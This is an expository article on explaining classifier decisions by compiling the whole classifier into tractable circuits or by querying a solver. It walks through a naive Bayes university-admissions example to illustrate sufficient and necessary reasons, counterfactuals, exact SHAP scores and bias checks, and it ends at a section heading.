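# Explaining a classifier by compiling it whole or by fitting a local surrogate

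## What a classifier computes and what an explanation of one decision says

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed list of classes, such as loan applications into approved and declined. Features are the properties it reads from each case, and an instance is one complete assignment of values to those features. Most classifiers are now trained on data, and the result can be hard to follow, whether it is a set of probabilities, several hundred decision trees that vote, or a neural network with millions of weights. A person who receives a decision may want to know why the classifier chose that class. Researchers in explainable AI have two broad ways of answering. They can translate the classifier into logic and reason about every instance it could receive, or they can run it on a sample of instances and fit a simple model to the outputs.

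*Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) treats every classifier, whatever its internal form, as a function from instances to classes. This function is enough to translate the classifier into logic, even if the classifier works with probabilities. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) calls it the classifier's decision function. For a probabilistic classifier with a positive class c and a threshold T, the decision function is f(x) = 1 if Pr(c | x) ≥ T, and f(x) = 0 otherwise. The decision depends only on whether the probability reaches the threshold. If every feature has finitely many values, there are finitely many instances, so one could in principle write f down as a table or a formula.

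Numeric features usually also have to be converted to intervals. If a decision tree compares a patient's age only with 18 and 40, it treats all ages from 18 up to 40 alike, so replacing the age with one of three intervals doesn't change any decision.

### The admissions classifier

Shih and colleagues illustrate their method with a small classifier that decides whether a university admits a student. It uses four yes/no features: work experience (W), being a first-time applicant (F), a pass in the entrance exam (E) and grades that meet the university's expectation (G). It is a naive Bayes classifier, so it treats the features as independent once the class is known. It needs only a prior probability for the class and two error rates per feature. The false positive rate is the chance that a student in the "reject" class has the feature, and the false negative rate is the chance that a student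 in the "admit" class lacks it.

Each entry in the two right-hand columns below is the factor by which a feature multiplies the odds of admission. These factors follow from the error rates by Bayes' rule.

| Feature | False positive rate | False negative rate | Factor if positive | Factor if negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.10 | 0.04 | 9.60 | 0.044 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.30 | 3.50 | 0.375 |
| E | 0.15 | 0.60 | 2.67 | 0.706 |
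| G | 0.11 | 0.03 | 8.82 | 0.034 |

The prior probability of admission is 0.30, so every student starts with odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The threshold is 0.50, which corresponds to odds of 1. Take a first-time applicant with work experience and a pass in the exam but poor grades. The odds are 0.43 × 9.60 × 3.50 × 2.67 × 0.034, which comes to about 1.29 before rounding, or a probability of 0.564. The classifier admits this student, narrowly. The same arithmetic for every possible student gives the whole decision function:

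| W | F | E | G | Probability of "admit" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | − | 0.0002 | reject |
| − | − | − | + | 0.0426 | reject |
| − | − | + | − | 0.0006 | reject |
| − | − | + | + | 0.1438 | reject |
| − | + | − | − | 0.0016 | reject |
| − | + | − | + | 0.2933 | reject |
| − | + | + | − | 0.0060 | reject |
| − | + | + | + | 0.6105 | admit |
| + | − | − | − | 0.0354 | reject |
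| + | − | − | + | 0.9057 | admit |
| + | − | + | − | 0.1218 | reject |
| + | − | + | + | 0.9732 | admit |
| + | + | − | − | 0.2552 | reject |
| + | + | − | + | 0.9890 | admit |
| + | + | + | − | 0.5642 | admit |
| + | + | + | + | 0.9971 | admit |

Six of the 16 rows end in admission, and they are exactly the rows that satisfy the short formula WG or WFE or FEG, where letters side by side mean "and". In four of them, the student has both work experience and good grades. In the other two, the student has F and E but only one of W and G.

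The formula contains no probabilities, and it makes the same decision as the naive Bayes classifier on every student. It would also describe some classifiers with different parameters. For example, the highest probability among the rejected students is 0.2933 and the lowest among the admitted students is 0.5642, so a threshold of 0.40 would not change any decision.

### Reasons for one decision

For the student with all four features positive, a sufficient reason for the decision is a minimal set of the student's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Minimal means that no value can be dropped without losing the guarantee. Work experience and good grades (WG) form one sufficient reason, since all four rows with W and G positive end in admission. The others are WFE and FEG. Sufficient reasons can differ in size: WFE has three features, but it is minimal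 because if any one is dropped, some student who matches the other two is rejected.

Sufficient reasons guarantee a decision. To identify what would overturn it, Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, define necessary reasons as minimal conditions that the instance satisfies and whose violation can change the decision. The all-positive student has five: "W or F", "W or E", "W or G", "F or G" and "E or G". Violating "E or G" means turning both features negative. The table shows that the probability of "admit" then falls to 0.2552, below the threshold, so the classifier would reject the student. Changing any single feature would leave the student admitted.

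The two kinds of reason determine each other. A change overturns the decision only if it breaks every sufficient reason, so each necessary reason must share a feature with each of WG, WFE and FEG. "E or G" shares G with WG, E with WFE, and both with FEG. A set of features that overlaps every sufficient reason is called a *hitting set*, and it is *minimal* if no feature can be removed without missing one of them. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that, in general, the necessary reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons, and vice versa. An algorithm that can list all the reasons of one kind can therefore compute the other kind from them.

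Suppose a rejected student has good grades but no work experience, has applied before and failed the exam. The probability is 0.0426. This rejection has two sufficient reasons. One is that the student lacks work experience and has applied before, and the other is that the student lacks work experience and failed the exam. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) joins all the sufficient reasons for a decision with "or" and calls the result the complete reason. Here, the complete reason is that the student lacks work experience and has either applied before or failed the exam. The necessary reasons can be read directly from it. One is the lack of work experience, and the other is "applied before or failed the exam".

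A counterfactual turns this into a statement about another possible student, such as "if you had work experience, the classifier would have admitted you." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explanations of this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their ideal counterfactual changes the values as little as possible and so describes the closest world in which the outcome is different. They leave the choice of distance measure to each case. If distance is the number of changed features, the closest admitted student is the one with work experience added (0.9057). The other minimal change is to F and E together (0.6105), but nobody can act on it because someone who has applied before cannot become a first-time applicant. Logic can be used to find the changes that would flip the decision, but a person still has to specify which of them are feasible.

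When features are yes/no, there is only one way to violate a necessary reason, so the reason fully determines its counterfactual. When features can take more values, there may be several ways to violate it, and the guarantee is only that at least one of them flips the decision. In an example from Darwiche's 2023 tutorial, a classifier marks a patient who is diabetic, overweight and has blood type A as positive for a disease, and "overweight or type A" is a necessary reason for the decision. Changing the patient to underweight and type O flips the decision, but changing to underweight and type AB does not.

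Terms in this field vary between papers. Shih and colleagues first called sufficient reasons "PI-explanations", after prime implicants, the older term in logic. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) equates them with abductive explanations, and Darwiche and Ji show that necessary reasons correspond to contrastive explanations. Some papers also use the same terms with different meanings. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) said a decision had a necessary reason only when it had exactly one sufficient reason. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses "sufficient reasons" for feature values that would lead to a *different* decision, nearly the reverse of the meaning here.

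### Guarantees and estimates

The claim "every student with work experience and good grades gets in" covers every matching instance, including those no applicant has ever presented, so a single exception would refute it. It needs no assumption about which students are common. The rule "first-time applicants with good grades get in" holds for only three of the four rows it matches. The exception is the student with neither work experience nor a pass in the exam.

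The precision of a rule is the share of matching instances that receive the explained class, and it depends on how one weights the instances. If all four rows count equally, this rule has a precision of 75%. Weighting them by the naive Bayes model's own probabilities makes the exception rare and raises the precision to about 92%. A sufficient reason has a precision of 100% under any weighting. Someone who only samples may not notice the difference between this rule and a sufficient reason, because five random draws miss the exception about 24% of the time with equal weights and about two-thirds of the time with the model's weights. More draws help, but in a classifier with 50 features the exception could be one instance in a billion.

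Anyone who can only query a classifier still has to rely on sampling. Methods that work under this restriction are called model-agnostic. The best known are LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs near one instance, and Anchors, which searches for high-precision rules. Darwiche's tutorial contrasts them with model-based methods, which use enough information about the classifier to characterize the instances in each class. According to Darwiche, model-agnostic methods tend to scale better but give up hard guarantees. Logic-based explanations can also be derived from a sample of a model's behaviour, as in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), but "every instance" then covers only the instances in the sample.

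A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the classifier near one instance. Its fidelity is the share of instances, within a stated region, on which it agrees with the classifier. Fidelity can vary greatly with the region, so a score means very little without it. Suppose the surrogate for the all-positive student is "admit everyone". The classifier admits all five instances within one change of this student, counting the student, so the surrogate has 100% fidelity there even though it explains nothing. Over all 16 instances, its fidelity is 37.5%. The surrogate "admit if W and G" agrees with the classifier on 14 of the 16 instances, but on only three of the five nearby ones.

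### Encoding, compilation and hard questions

Darwiche and Ji further divide model-based methods into those that reason on a symbolic encoding of the classifier and those that also compile the encoding into a tractable circuit. An encoding is a logical formula, or a set of constraints, with the same input-output behaviour as the classifier. For example, "WG or WFE or FEG" is an encoding of the admissions classifier. Compilation produces a circuit on which answering chosen questions takes only polynomial time in the circuit's size, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of that size. Shih and colleagues compile naive Bayes classifiers into ordered binary decision diagrams (OBDDs), graphs that test the features in one fixed order, on which counting the positive instances takes linear time. Tractability is therefore always relative to the size of the representation, so a circuit with a trillion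 nodes can be tractable but too large to use.

An encoding gives no such guarantee, because even simple questions about a formula can be hard to answer. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) ranks the relevant problems by complexity. Satisfiability, or SAT, asks whether any input makes a formula true. It belongs to NP, the class of yes/no problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes"; for SAT, the proof is an input that makes the formula true. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for everything in NP. Nobody has found such a method or shown that none exists. Counting the inputs that make a formula true, known as #SAT or model counting, is the standard problem of the class #P. A related yes/no problem, which asks whether a majority of inputs make the formula true, belongs to the class PP, which includes all of NP. A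 task is counting-hard if it is at least as hard as #SAT. The admissions formula shows on a small scale why counting is difficult. WG covers four instances, WFE two and FEG two, for a total of eight, but the correct count is six because the all-positive student appears in all three groups. With thousands of overlapping groups, nobody knows a fast way to correct for the overlaps in every case.

A SAT solver can check whether a set of feature values guarantees a decision by searching for a matching instance that gets the other class. Computing the exact precision of a rule or the exact fidelity of a surrogate requires counting instances.

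NP-hardness does not imply that a problem takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that SAT with three literals per clause (a literal is a variable or its negation) needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm beats this bound for any fixed clause length and also counts solutions. NP-hardness results still stand because they never depended on the hypothesis. The algorithm also doesn't speed up solvers in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers anything a computer could store.

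To explain a decision, a person can compile the whole classifier, encode it and ask a solver one question at a time, rely only on queries to the classifier, or fit a local surrogate and encode that instead. When an exact answer is feasible to compute, there is little reason to use an estimate, at least if the explanation is supposed to be true of the classifier. The choice then depends on which classifiers people can encode at a manageable size and how often local explanations are wrong about the classifier.

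## The case for compiling the whole classifier

Adnan Darwiche, Arthur Choi, Andy Shih and their colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, translate a classifier's entire decision function into a tractable circuit. This can take a lot of time and memory, but it only has to be done once. They can then answer many kinds of question about the classifier exactly, often in a single pass through the circuit. Darwiche explains in *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* (2022) that the original motive was to spread the work of compiling over a large number of questions, so that the share for each is small. A bank that has to explain thousands of loan decisions and show a regulator that a higher income never counts against an applicant could use the same circuit for both.

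Most classifiers, as trained, don't allow efficient answers to questions about their decisions. In *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) studied nine questions users might ask, such as finding one sufficient reason, listing counterfactuals, counting the instances in a class and checking whether a feature only ever pushes the decision one way. Decision trees allow polynomial-time answers to all nine. For random forests, boosted trees, neural networks with yes/no inputs and even ordered lists of if-then rules, none of the nine has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

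These are worst-case results about whole families of classifiers, so a particular forest may still be easy to analyse. The favourable results for decision trees also depend on the size of the tree, and a tree that behaves exactly like a given forest could be enormous. Compiled circuits are attractive because they keep much of what makes trees easy to analyse, and for some functions they are exponentially smaller than any decision tree.

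### Merging equivalent branches

In *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, first presented in 2003, Chan and Darwiche (2012) showed how to compile a naive Bayes classifier without going through every instance. The obvious way to compile the admissions classifier is with a tree that tests work experience (W), grades (G), first-time application (F) and the entrance exam (E) in turn. This tree has 15 decision nodes, and each extra feature would roughly double that number.

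Chan and Darwiche noticed that once some features are known, the remaining features form a smaller naive Bayes classifier with different starting odds. Every student starts with odds of admission of 0.43. Work experience multiplies these odds by 9.60, so for students who have it, the classifier over G, F and E starts from odds of 4.11. Two such classifiers over the same remaining features differ only in their starting odds, and they make the same decisions if those odds fall within the same range, which Chan and Darwiche call an equivalence interval. Branches whose odds fall in the same interval can therefore share a node.

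After the tests of W and G, the admissions classifier has four branches:

| W | G | Odds so far | Decision on the remaining features |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 36.3 | always admit |
| + | − | 0.139 | admit if F and E |
| − | + | 0.168 | admit if F and E |
| − | − | 0.0006 | always reject |

F and E together multiply the odds by 9.33 if both are positive and by at most 2.47 otherwise. Admission requires odds of at least 1, so the rest of the classifier reduces to "F and E" when the odds so far are at least 1/9.33 = 0.107 and below 1/2.47 = 0.405. The odds on both middle branches are in this interval, so the two branches merge.

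With 30 features left instead of two, nobody could find the interval by trying every combination, so the algorithm builds it from the bottom up. When only E is left, the decision depends on E if the odds are between 0.375 and 1.417. A positive F multiplies the odds by 3.50, so the odds before the test of F must be between 0.375/3.50 = 0.107 and 1.417/3.50 = 0.405. A negative F multiplies them by 0.375 and must end in rejection, which only requires odds below 1 before the test. Both conditions hold from 0.107 to 0.405, and the algorithm stores this interval with the node when it first reaches it, on the branch with W positive and G negative. When it later reaches the other middle branch with odds of 0.168, it finds the stored interval and links to the existing node instead of exploring F and E again.

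The finished diagram has five decision nodes. The two tests of G need separate nodes, G1 and G2, because grades have different consequences for students with and without work experience.

| Node | If the feature is positive | If the feature is negative |
|---|---|---|
| W | go to G1 | go to G2 |
| G1 | admit | go to F |
| G2 | go to F | reject |
| F | go to E | reject |
| E | admit | reject |

Merging alone would leave nine nodes, because the basic algorithm keeps tests that make no difference, such as testing F for a student who already has W and G. An optional clean-up step removes these tests. This step matters a lot in this small example, but Chan and Darwiche found that it shrank most of their diagrams by less than 5%.

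The diagram's size also depends on the order in which the features are tested. The order W, F, G, E would take seven nodes instead of five. In the worst case, the diagram for a naive Bayes classifier grows exponentially in half the number of features. Shih and colleagues proved that compiling one is NP-hard, so the one-time compilation can require too much computation to be practical. Researchers have nevertheless applied the merging idea to other models, including a small neural network that recognizes handwritten digits.

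### Four families of circuit

The diagram above is an OBDD, the strictest of four families that researchers commonly use. All four are circuits of and-gates and or-gates that negate only single features. They differ in how they restrict the gates, and each restriction makes more questions easy to answer.

The least restrictive family is DNNF, short for decomposable negation normal form. In a DNNF circuit, the inputs of an and-gate never share a feature, a property called decomposability. If each input can be true on its own, they can all be true together, because no feature would need two different values. Satisfiability can therefore be checked in one pass from the bottom of the circuit to the top. The formula "WG or WFE or FEG" is already a DNNF, but that is not enough for counting, because its three groups overlap.

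Counting becomes easy if the circuit is also deterministic, meaning that no instance makes more than one input of an or-gate true. Circuits with both properties form the family d-DNNF. The admissions formula can be written as "W and G, or else exactly one of W and G together with F and E." No student satisfies both parts, so their counts can be added. The first part covers four students because F and E are free. The second covers two, because there are two ways to have exactly one of W and G and only one way to have both F and E. In general, one multiplies counts at and-gates and adds them at or-gates. Both inputs of an or-gate must mention the same features before their counts are added, so the circuit may need padding with conditions like "F or not F", which takes at most quadratic time.

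A sentential decision diagram (SDD) branches on formulas instead of single features. For the admissions classifier, it could branch on "both W and G", "exactly one of them" and "neither", which lead to "admit", "admit if F and E" and "reject" respectively. Every student meets one and only one of these conditions. A fixed tree over the features determines which features appear in the conditions and which appear in the formulas that follow them. Negating those formulas while keeping the conditions gives a circuit for rejection in linear time. An OBDD is the special case in which every condition concerns one feature and the features come in a fixed order.

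| Family | Restriction | Examples of questions it makes easy |
|---|---|---|
| DNNF | inputs of an and-gate share no features | Can any instance that matches these values be admitted? |
| d-DNNF | also, at most one input of an or-gate is true | How many instances are admitted? Are most of them? |
| SDD | also, branches follow a fixed tree over the features, and exactly one condition holds at each branching | How many instances are rejected? Do most settings of W and G lead to admission for most settings of F and E? |
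| OBDD | branches test one feature at a time, in a fixed order | Do two classifiers agree on every instance? Can a positive feature ever hurt? |

For a general formula, the nested question in the SDD row is much harder than counting. Darwiche shows that an SDD lets us answer such questions in linear time if its tree separates the two groups of features appropriately. In the admissions example the answer is no, because only students with both W and G are admitted for most settings of F and E.

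Every OBDD is an SDD, every SDD is a d-DNNF and every d-DNNF is a DNNF. Each move to a stricter family can make the smallest possible circuit exponentially larger for some functions, so it makes sense to compile into the loosest family that supports the questions one needs to answer. Counting, for example, does not require an OBDD.

### Reading reasons off a circuit

If the classifier is an OBDD, there is a simple rule for computing the complete reason for a decision, the "or" of all its sufficient reasons. Start at the bottom, where the reason is "true" if the outcome is the explained class and "false" if it isn't. Then suppose a node tests feature X, the instance has the value x, and this value leads to branch A, while the other value leads to branch B. The reason at the node is

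reason(A) and (x or reason(B)).

In words, the instance's own branch must lead to the decision, and either the value x stays as it is or the other branch must lead to the decision as well. For the student with all four features positive, the rule gives:

| Node | Reason for admission |
|---|---|
| E | E |
| F | F and E |
| G1 | G or FE |
| G2 | FEG |
| W | (G or FE) and (W or FEG) |

The last row is the complete reason. Multiplying it out gives the three sufficient reasons, WG, WFE and FEG. Splitting it into "or" conditions gives the five necessary reasons, such as "G or F" and "W or E". Someone who followed only this student's path through the diagram would see tests of W and G and find the reason WG. The other two come from comparing branches.

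The rule is a case of a more general operation that Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, call universal literal quantification. For a yes/no feature X with value x in the instance, the operation replaces a formula by

(the formula with X set to x) and (x or the formula with X set to its other value).

Applying the operator to every value in the instance produces the complete reason. On a large circuit, we want to apply it gate by gate. This always works at and-gates, but at or-gates it is only guaranteed to work when the inputs share no features. Circuits whose or-gates all meet this condition are called *or-decomposable*. DNNF places the same restriction on and-gates instead, so a circuit in DNNF can still have or-gates where the method fails.

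Processing a classifier gate by gate can miss sufficient reasons, as an example from Darwiche and Hirth shows. The classifier returns yes if "X and Z" or "Y and not Z" holds, and all three features of the instance are positive. Processing the two parts separately gives XZ from the first and nothing from the second, because the instance has Z. But XY is also a sufficient reason, because when X and Y are positive the answer is yes whatever Z is. The method misses XY because both parts depend on Z.

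The usual translation of a decision node, "X and A, or not X and B", has the same defect. In his 2023 tutorial, Darwiche describes a construction from his work with Ji that writes the node as "(not X or A) and (X or B)". This formula is equivalent, but only its or-gates combine X directly with A or B. If no path tests a feature twice, X doesn't appear in A or B, so the circuit is or-decomposable and the simple rule applies. OBDDs always satisfy this condition. A random forest generally doesn't give such a circuit, even if each of its trees does, because the majority vote combines trees that test the same features.

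Computing the complete reason takes linear time however many sufficient reasons there are, which matters because there can be far too many to list. If a decision holds because an instance satisfies "A1 or B1", "A2 or B2" and so on up to "A20 or B20", and all 40 features are positive, the decision has 20 necessary reasons and 1,048,576 sufficient reasons, but the complete reason mentions each feature only once. Darwiche and Hirth show how to query the complete reason without listing the sufficient reasons. For example, to find out whether a feature value belongs to every sufficient reason, one sets it to false and checks in linear time whether the complete reason can still be true.

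Some questions stay hard even after compiling the classifier. Darwiche and Ji show that finding a single shortest sufficient reason is hard for a broad class of complete reasons, including those that come from SDDs. This is unfortunate because people usually want to read a short reason.

Complete reasons can also be uninformative when features have more than two values. In an example from Darwiche's tutorial, a decision tree splits age at 18 and 40 and body mass index (BMI) at 25, 27 and 30. For a patient aged 42 with a BMI of 28, the complete reason is that the patient is at least 40 and has a BMI from 27 up to 30, which only repeats the patient's own intervals. A newer version, the general reason, can combine intervals. Here, it is that the patient is either at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27, or at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25.

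General reasons also remove the uncertainty about which violations of a necessary reason flip the decision. For the diabetic, overweight patient with blood type A, the general necessary reasons that involve weight and blood type are "overweight, or type A, B or AB" and "not of normal weight, or type A or B". Violating either one in any way flips the diagnosis.

### Exact Shapley scores

Many users want a number for each feature instead of a logical condition. The most popular choice is the Shapley score, usually under the name SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among players. Let φ(S) be the share of admitted students among all those who match the explained student on the features in S. With n features, the score of feature x is the sum, over all sets S that don't contain x, of

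[|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [φ(S with x added) − φ(S)].

The first factor is the probability that exactly the features in S come before x in a random order. The score is therefore the average change in the admission rate from revealing the student's value of x when the features are revealed in random order.

If all 16 students are equally likely, the admission rate is 6/16, or 0.375, before anything is known about the all-positive student. Revealing W raises it to 0.625, and revealing G next raises it to 1, so F and E get no credit in this order. Other orders divide the credit differently. Averaged over all 24 orders, W and G score 0.198 each, and F and E score 0.115 each. The scores sum to 0.625, the difference between 1 and the initial 0.375.

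The definition of the SHAP score involves every subset of the features, so computing it directly is infeasible for 50 features. *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2020) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for circuits that are both deterministic and decomposable, which include d-DNNFs, SDDs and OBDDs. The weight of each subset depends only on its size, so the algorithm needs only the total change for each size k. An admitted student who matches the explained student on m features matches on every feature in "m choose k" subsets of size k, so the algorithm needs only the number of admitted students for each m.

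A pass through the circuit produces these numbers. It gives each gate a list of how many of the assignments that make the gate true match the explained student on no features, on one, on two and so on. To score W, we first fix W as positive, which leaves the condition "G, or not G and F and E".

- The input G has the list (0, 1), and a free feature has the list (1, 1). And-gates multiply lists in the way one multiplies polynomials, so G with F and E free has the list (0, 1, 2, 1).
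- "Not G and F and E" has the list (0, 0, 1, 0), because its single assignment matches the student on two features.
- The or-gate adds the lists, giving (0, 1, 3, 1).

With W negative, admission requires G, F and E, and the list is (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying the entries by "m choose k" and adding the products gives the second and third columns below. The total change is the difference between these columns, divided by 2^(4 − k).

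| Size k | W positive | W negative | Total change | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.250 | 1/4 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 0.875 | 1/12 | 0.0729 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.750 | 1/12 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

The contributions sum to 0.198. Adding lists at an or-gate is correct only because the circuit is deterministic, and multiplying them at an and-gate only because it is decomposable.

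Arenas and colleagues show that computing Shapley scores becomes counting-hard if either property is missing. Their proof uses the fact that, for any yes/no classifier under uniform inputs, the number of positive instances equals 2^n times the difference between the decision (1 or 0) and the sum of the scores. Here, that is 16 × (1 − 0.625) = 6. Computing the scores is therefore at least as hard as counting the positive instances.

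*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) examines whether one can at least approximate Shapley scores for formulas that join groups of conditions with "or", like "WG or WFE or FEG". An efficient randomised method can estimate, to within any chosen percentage, how many inputs satisfy such a formula. Under standard complexity assumptions, no such method exists for Shapley scores, even if the formula has no negations and no group has more than two features. Deciding which of two features has the higher score is also intractable for formulas without negations.

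Sampling is still useful despite these results. A Shapley score is an average of numbers between −1 and 1, so random sampling can estimate it to within, say, 0.01 with high probability. But sampling can't guarantee a small percentage error on a tiny score, or the right order for two features that are almost tied.

The exact algorithm works only for distributions in which the features are independent, including the uniform distribution. The 2021 paper extends it to features with more than two values. But exam results and grades are hardly independent among real applicants, so the scores can be exact for a distribution that doesn't match those applicants. The scores also don't identify which combinations of features guarantee a decision. F and E together have a higher total score (0.229) than W alone (0.198), but neither the pair nor W alone is enough for admission.

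### Questions about every decision at once

A method that explains one decision at a time can answer a question about the whole classifier only if someone first turns it into questions about single decisions. With a circuit, one can often ask the question directly. Shih and colleagues took a naive Bayes classifier that guesses the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes and compiled it into an OBDD with 630 nodes. The classifier labels 32,256 of the 65,536 possible voting records Republican. Across all its decisions they found 506 sufficient reasons, the shortest of which fix nine votes. Darwiche and Hirth later wrote that the algorithm used to find these reasons can miss some, so 506 may be too low. A computer could also check all 65,536 records one by one, so the example illustrates what one can learn from a circuit but is weaker evidence that one is needed.

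The voting classifier also illustrates a second type of explanation, the *minimum-cardinality explanation*. For a positive decision, this is a smallest set of positive features that would have been enough if the other positive features had been negative and the negative ones had stayed the same. One Republican had voted yes seven times, and three of these votes (on physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador and crime) would have kept the label if the other four had been no. A sufficient reason for the same decision needs at least nine votes, some of them no-votes, because it has to hold however the member voted on everything else. An OBDD gives the minimum-cardinality explanations in linear time.

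A classifier is monotone if turning a feature from negative to positive never turns a yes into a no. For monotone classifiers, the minimum-cardinality explanations are the same as the shortest sufficient reasons, so the shortest reasons are easy to find if the classifier is an OBDD. Checking monotonicity is difficult for Bayesian networks in general, but on an OBDD it takes time quadratic in the number of nodes. The admissions classifier is monotone, but the voting classifier is not. The check is useful beyond explanation, since a university would presumably want to know whether passing the exam could ever cause an applicant to be rejected.

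Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender or ethnicity, could change it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. Suppose the university isn't allowed to consider whether students have applied before. The all-positive student's admission is unbiased, because the reason WG doesn't contain F. But another of the student's reasons is WFE, and a sufficient reason containing F proves that the classifier is biased against someone. This bias appears in the table of decisions, where a first-time applicant with work experience, a pass in the exam and poor grades gets in (0.5642) and a repeat applicant with the same record doesn't (0.1218).

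Even if F were absent from one student's reasons, it could still affect decisions about other students. To check all students at once, one can fix F as positive in one copy of the OBDD and as negative in another, then test whether the two copies are equivalent. This test detects only direct use of a feature, so a classifier that ignores ethnicity but relies on postcode would pass if ethnicity were the only protected feature.

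The same equivalence test can compare two versions of a classifier. Chan and Darwiche suggest using it to check whether rounding the probabilities changes any decision, or whether a new medical test could change a diagnosis. If the versions differ, one can combine their diagrams and count the inputs on which they disagree. For example, raising the admissions threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 changes the decision for one of the 16 possible students, the one with a probability of 0.5642. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) applies compiled diagrams to similar checks in medical diagnosis and educational assessment.

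Retraining can make a compiled circuit out of date, which weakens the argument that the classifier needs compiling only once. The merging algorithm partly addresses this problem because it also computes an equivalence interval for the root of the diagram. For the admissions classifier, this interval runs from odds of 0.331 to 1.033, so the university could change the prior probability of admission from 0.30 to anything between about 0.25 and 0.50 and keep using the same five nodes. If the prior rose to 0.55, at least one decision would change and the university would have to compile the classifier again.

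## The case for encoding the classifier and asking a solver about one decision

Someone who wants to explain a single rejected application may not need a circuit that covers every possible applicant. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, argue that an exact explanation requires encoding the whole classifier but not compiling it into a circuit. They write the classifier as a set of constraints and compute a sufficient reason only when a user asks for one. They compute it with a solver, a general program for finding values that satisfy constraints.

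Ignatiev and colleagues object to compilation because the compiled form can be exponentially large and because Shih and colleagues' method only handled Bayesian network classifiers. A solver can work with any classifier that can be written as constraints it accepts. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore call their approach "model-agnostic", but unlike LIME, it needs the classifier's internals.

### Dropping one feature value at a time

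The basic procedure is a deletion algorithm. It starts with all the feature values of the instance and goes through them one at a time. At each step it removes a value and has the solver search for an instance that matches the remaining values but gets a different class. If there is none, the remaining values still guarantee the decision, so the removed value stays out. If there is one, the value goes back in. In logical terms, the solver checks whether the remaining values, the encoding and the negation of the decision can all be true together.

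For the student with all four features positive, taking the features in the order W, F, E, G gives:

| Value taken out | Values still fixed | A rejected student who matches them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | F, E, G | none | W stays out |
| F | E, G | no work experience, applied before (0.1438) | F goes back |
| E | F, G | no work experience, failed the exam (0.2933) | E goes back |
| G | F, E | no work experience, poor grades (0.0060) | G goes back |

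After four solver calls, the algorithm returns the sufficient reason FEG. One pass is enough because removing values only lets more students match. The student who refuted "E and G" would also refute any subset of it, so the algorithm doesn't need to test F again.

The order of the features determines which reason the algorithm finds. Starting with F and E gives the shorter reason WG, and starting with G gives WFE. When Ignatiev and colleagues went through the pixels of a handwritten digit from the top left to the bottom right, the explanation consisted of the bottom part of the image. It was correct but gave a person little idea why the image was a 3. Removing the pixels furthest from the centre first gave more sensible results.

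With n features, the algorithm needs n calls, each of which solves an NP problem. How hard the calls are depends on the classifier. For a decision tree, one can check whether any path that agrees with the remaining values ends in another class. For a monotone classifier, one doesn't need a solver. Among the students with E and G, the one with W and F negative is the hardest to admit, so running the admissions classifier on that student is enough. There is a separate fast method for naive Bayes classifiers, even those that aren't monotone. For boosted trees and neural networks, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

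### Finding a smallest reason

A user might prefer the shortest possible reason, but the deletion algorithm doesn't guarantee one. Checking a proposed set of values only requires searching for one counterexample, but finding a smallest set requires determining whether any set of at most k values has no counterexample, and the number of candidate sets can be exponential. This problem is hard for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP that contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?" Even with a solver that answered every NP question instantly, the known methods can need exponentially many calls.

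Ignatiev and colleagues use a method based on hitting sets, which often avoids trying most of the candidates. It begins with the empty set and checks whether it guarantees the decision. If it doesn't, the solver returns a counterexample, and every sufficient reason must contain at least one of the features on which the counterexample differs from the instance. The method then proposes a smallest set that meets all the requirements collected so far. One possible run for the all-positive student is:

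| Proposed reason | Counterexample differs on | New requirement |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | E, G | E or G |
| G | W, E | W or E |
| E | F, G | F or G |
| E, G | W, F | W or F |
| E, F | W, G | W or G |
| W, G | no counterexample | none |

The method stops at WG, and no smaller set works because no single feature meets all five requirements. These requirements are the student's five necessary reasons, which follows from the hitting-set relation between the two kinds of reason. On larger problems, the method can often stop before finding them all.

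Ignatiev and colleagues ran experiments on 12 small datasets, using neural networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. For a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, the deletion algorithm took 0.06 seconds and returned 11.4 features on average. The smallest reasons averaged 9.4 features and took 2.9 seconds to find, nearly 50 times as long. For three datasets, the search for smallest reasons didn't finish within the 30 minutes allowed for each. The authors doubt that the shorter reasons are worth the extra time.

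### Boosted trees as constraints

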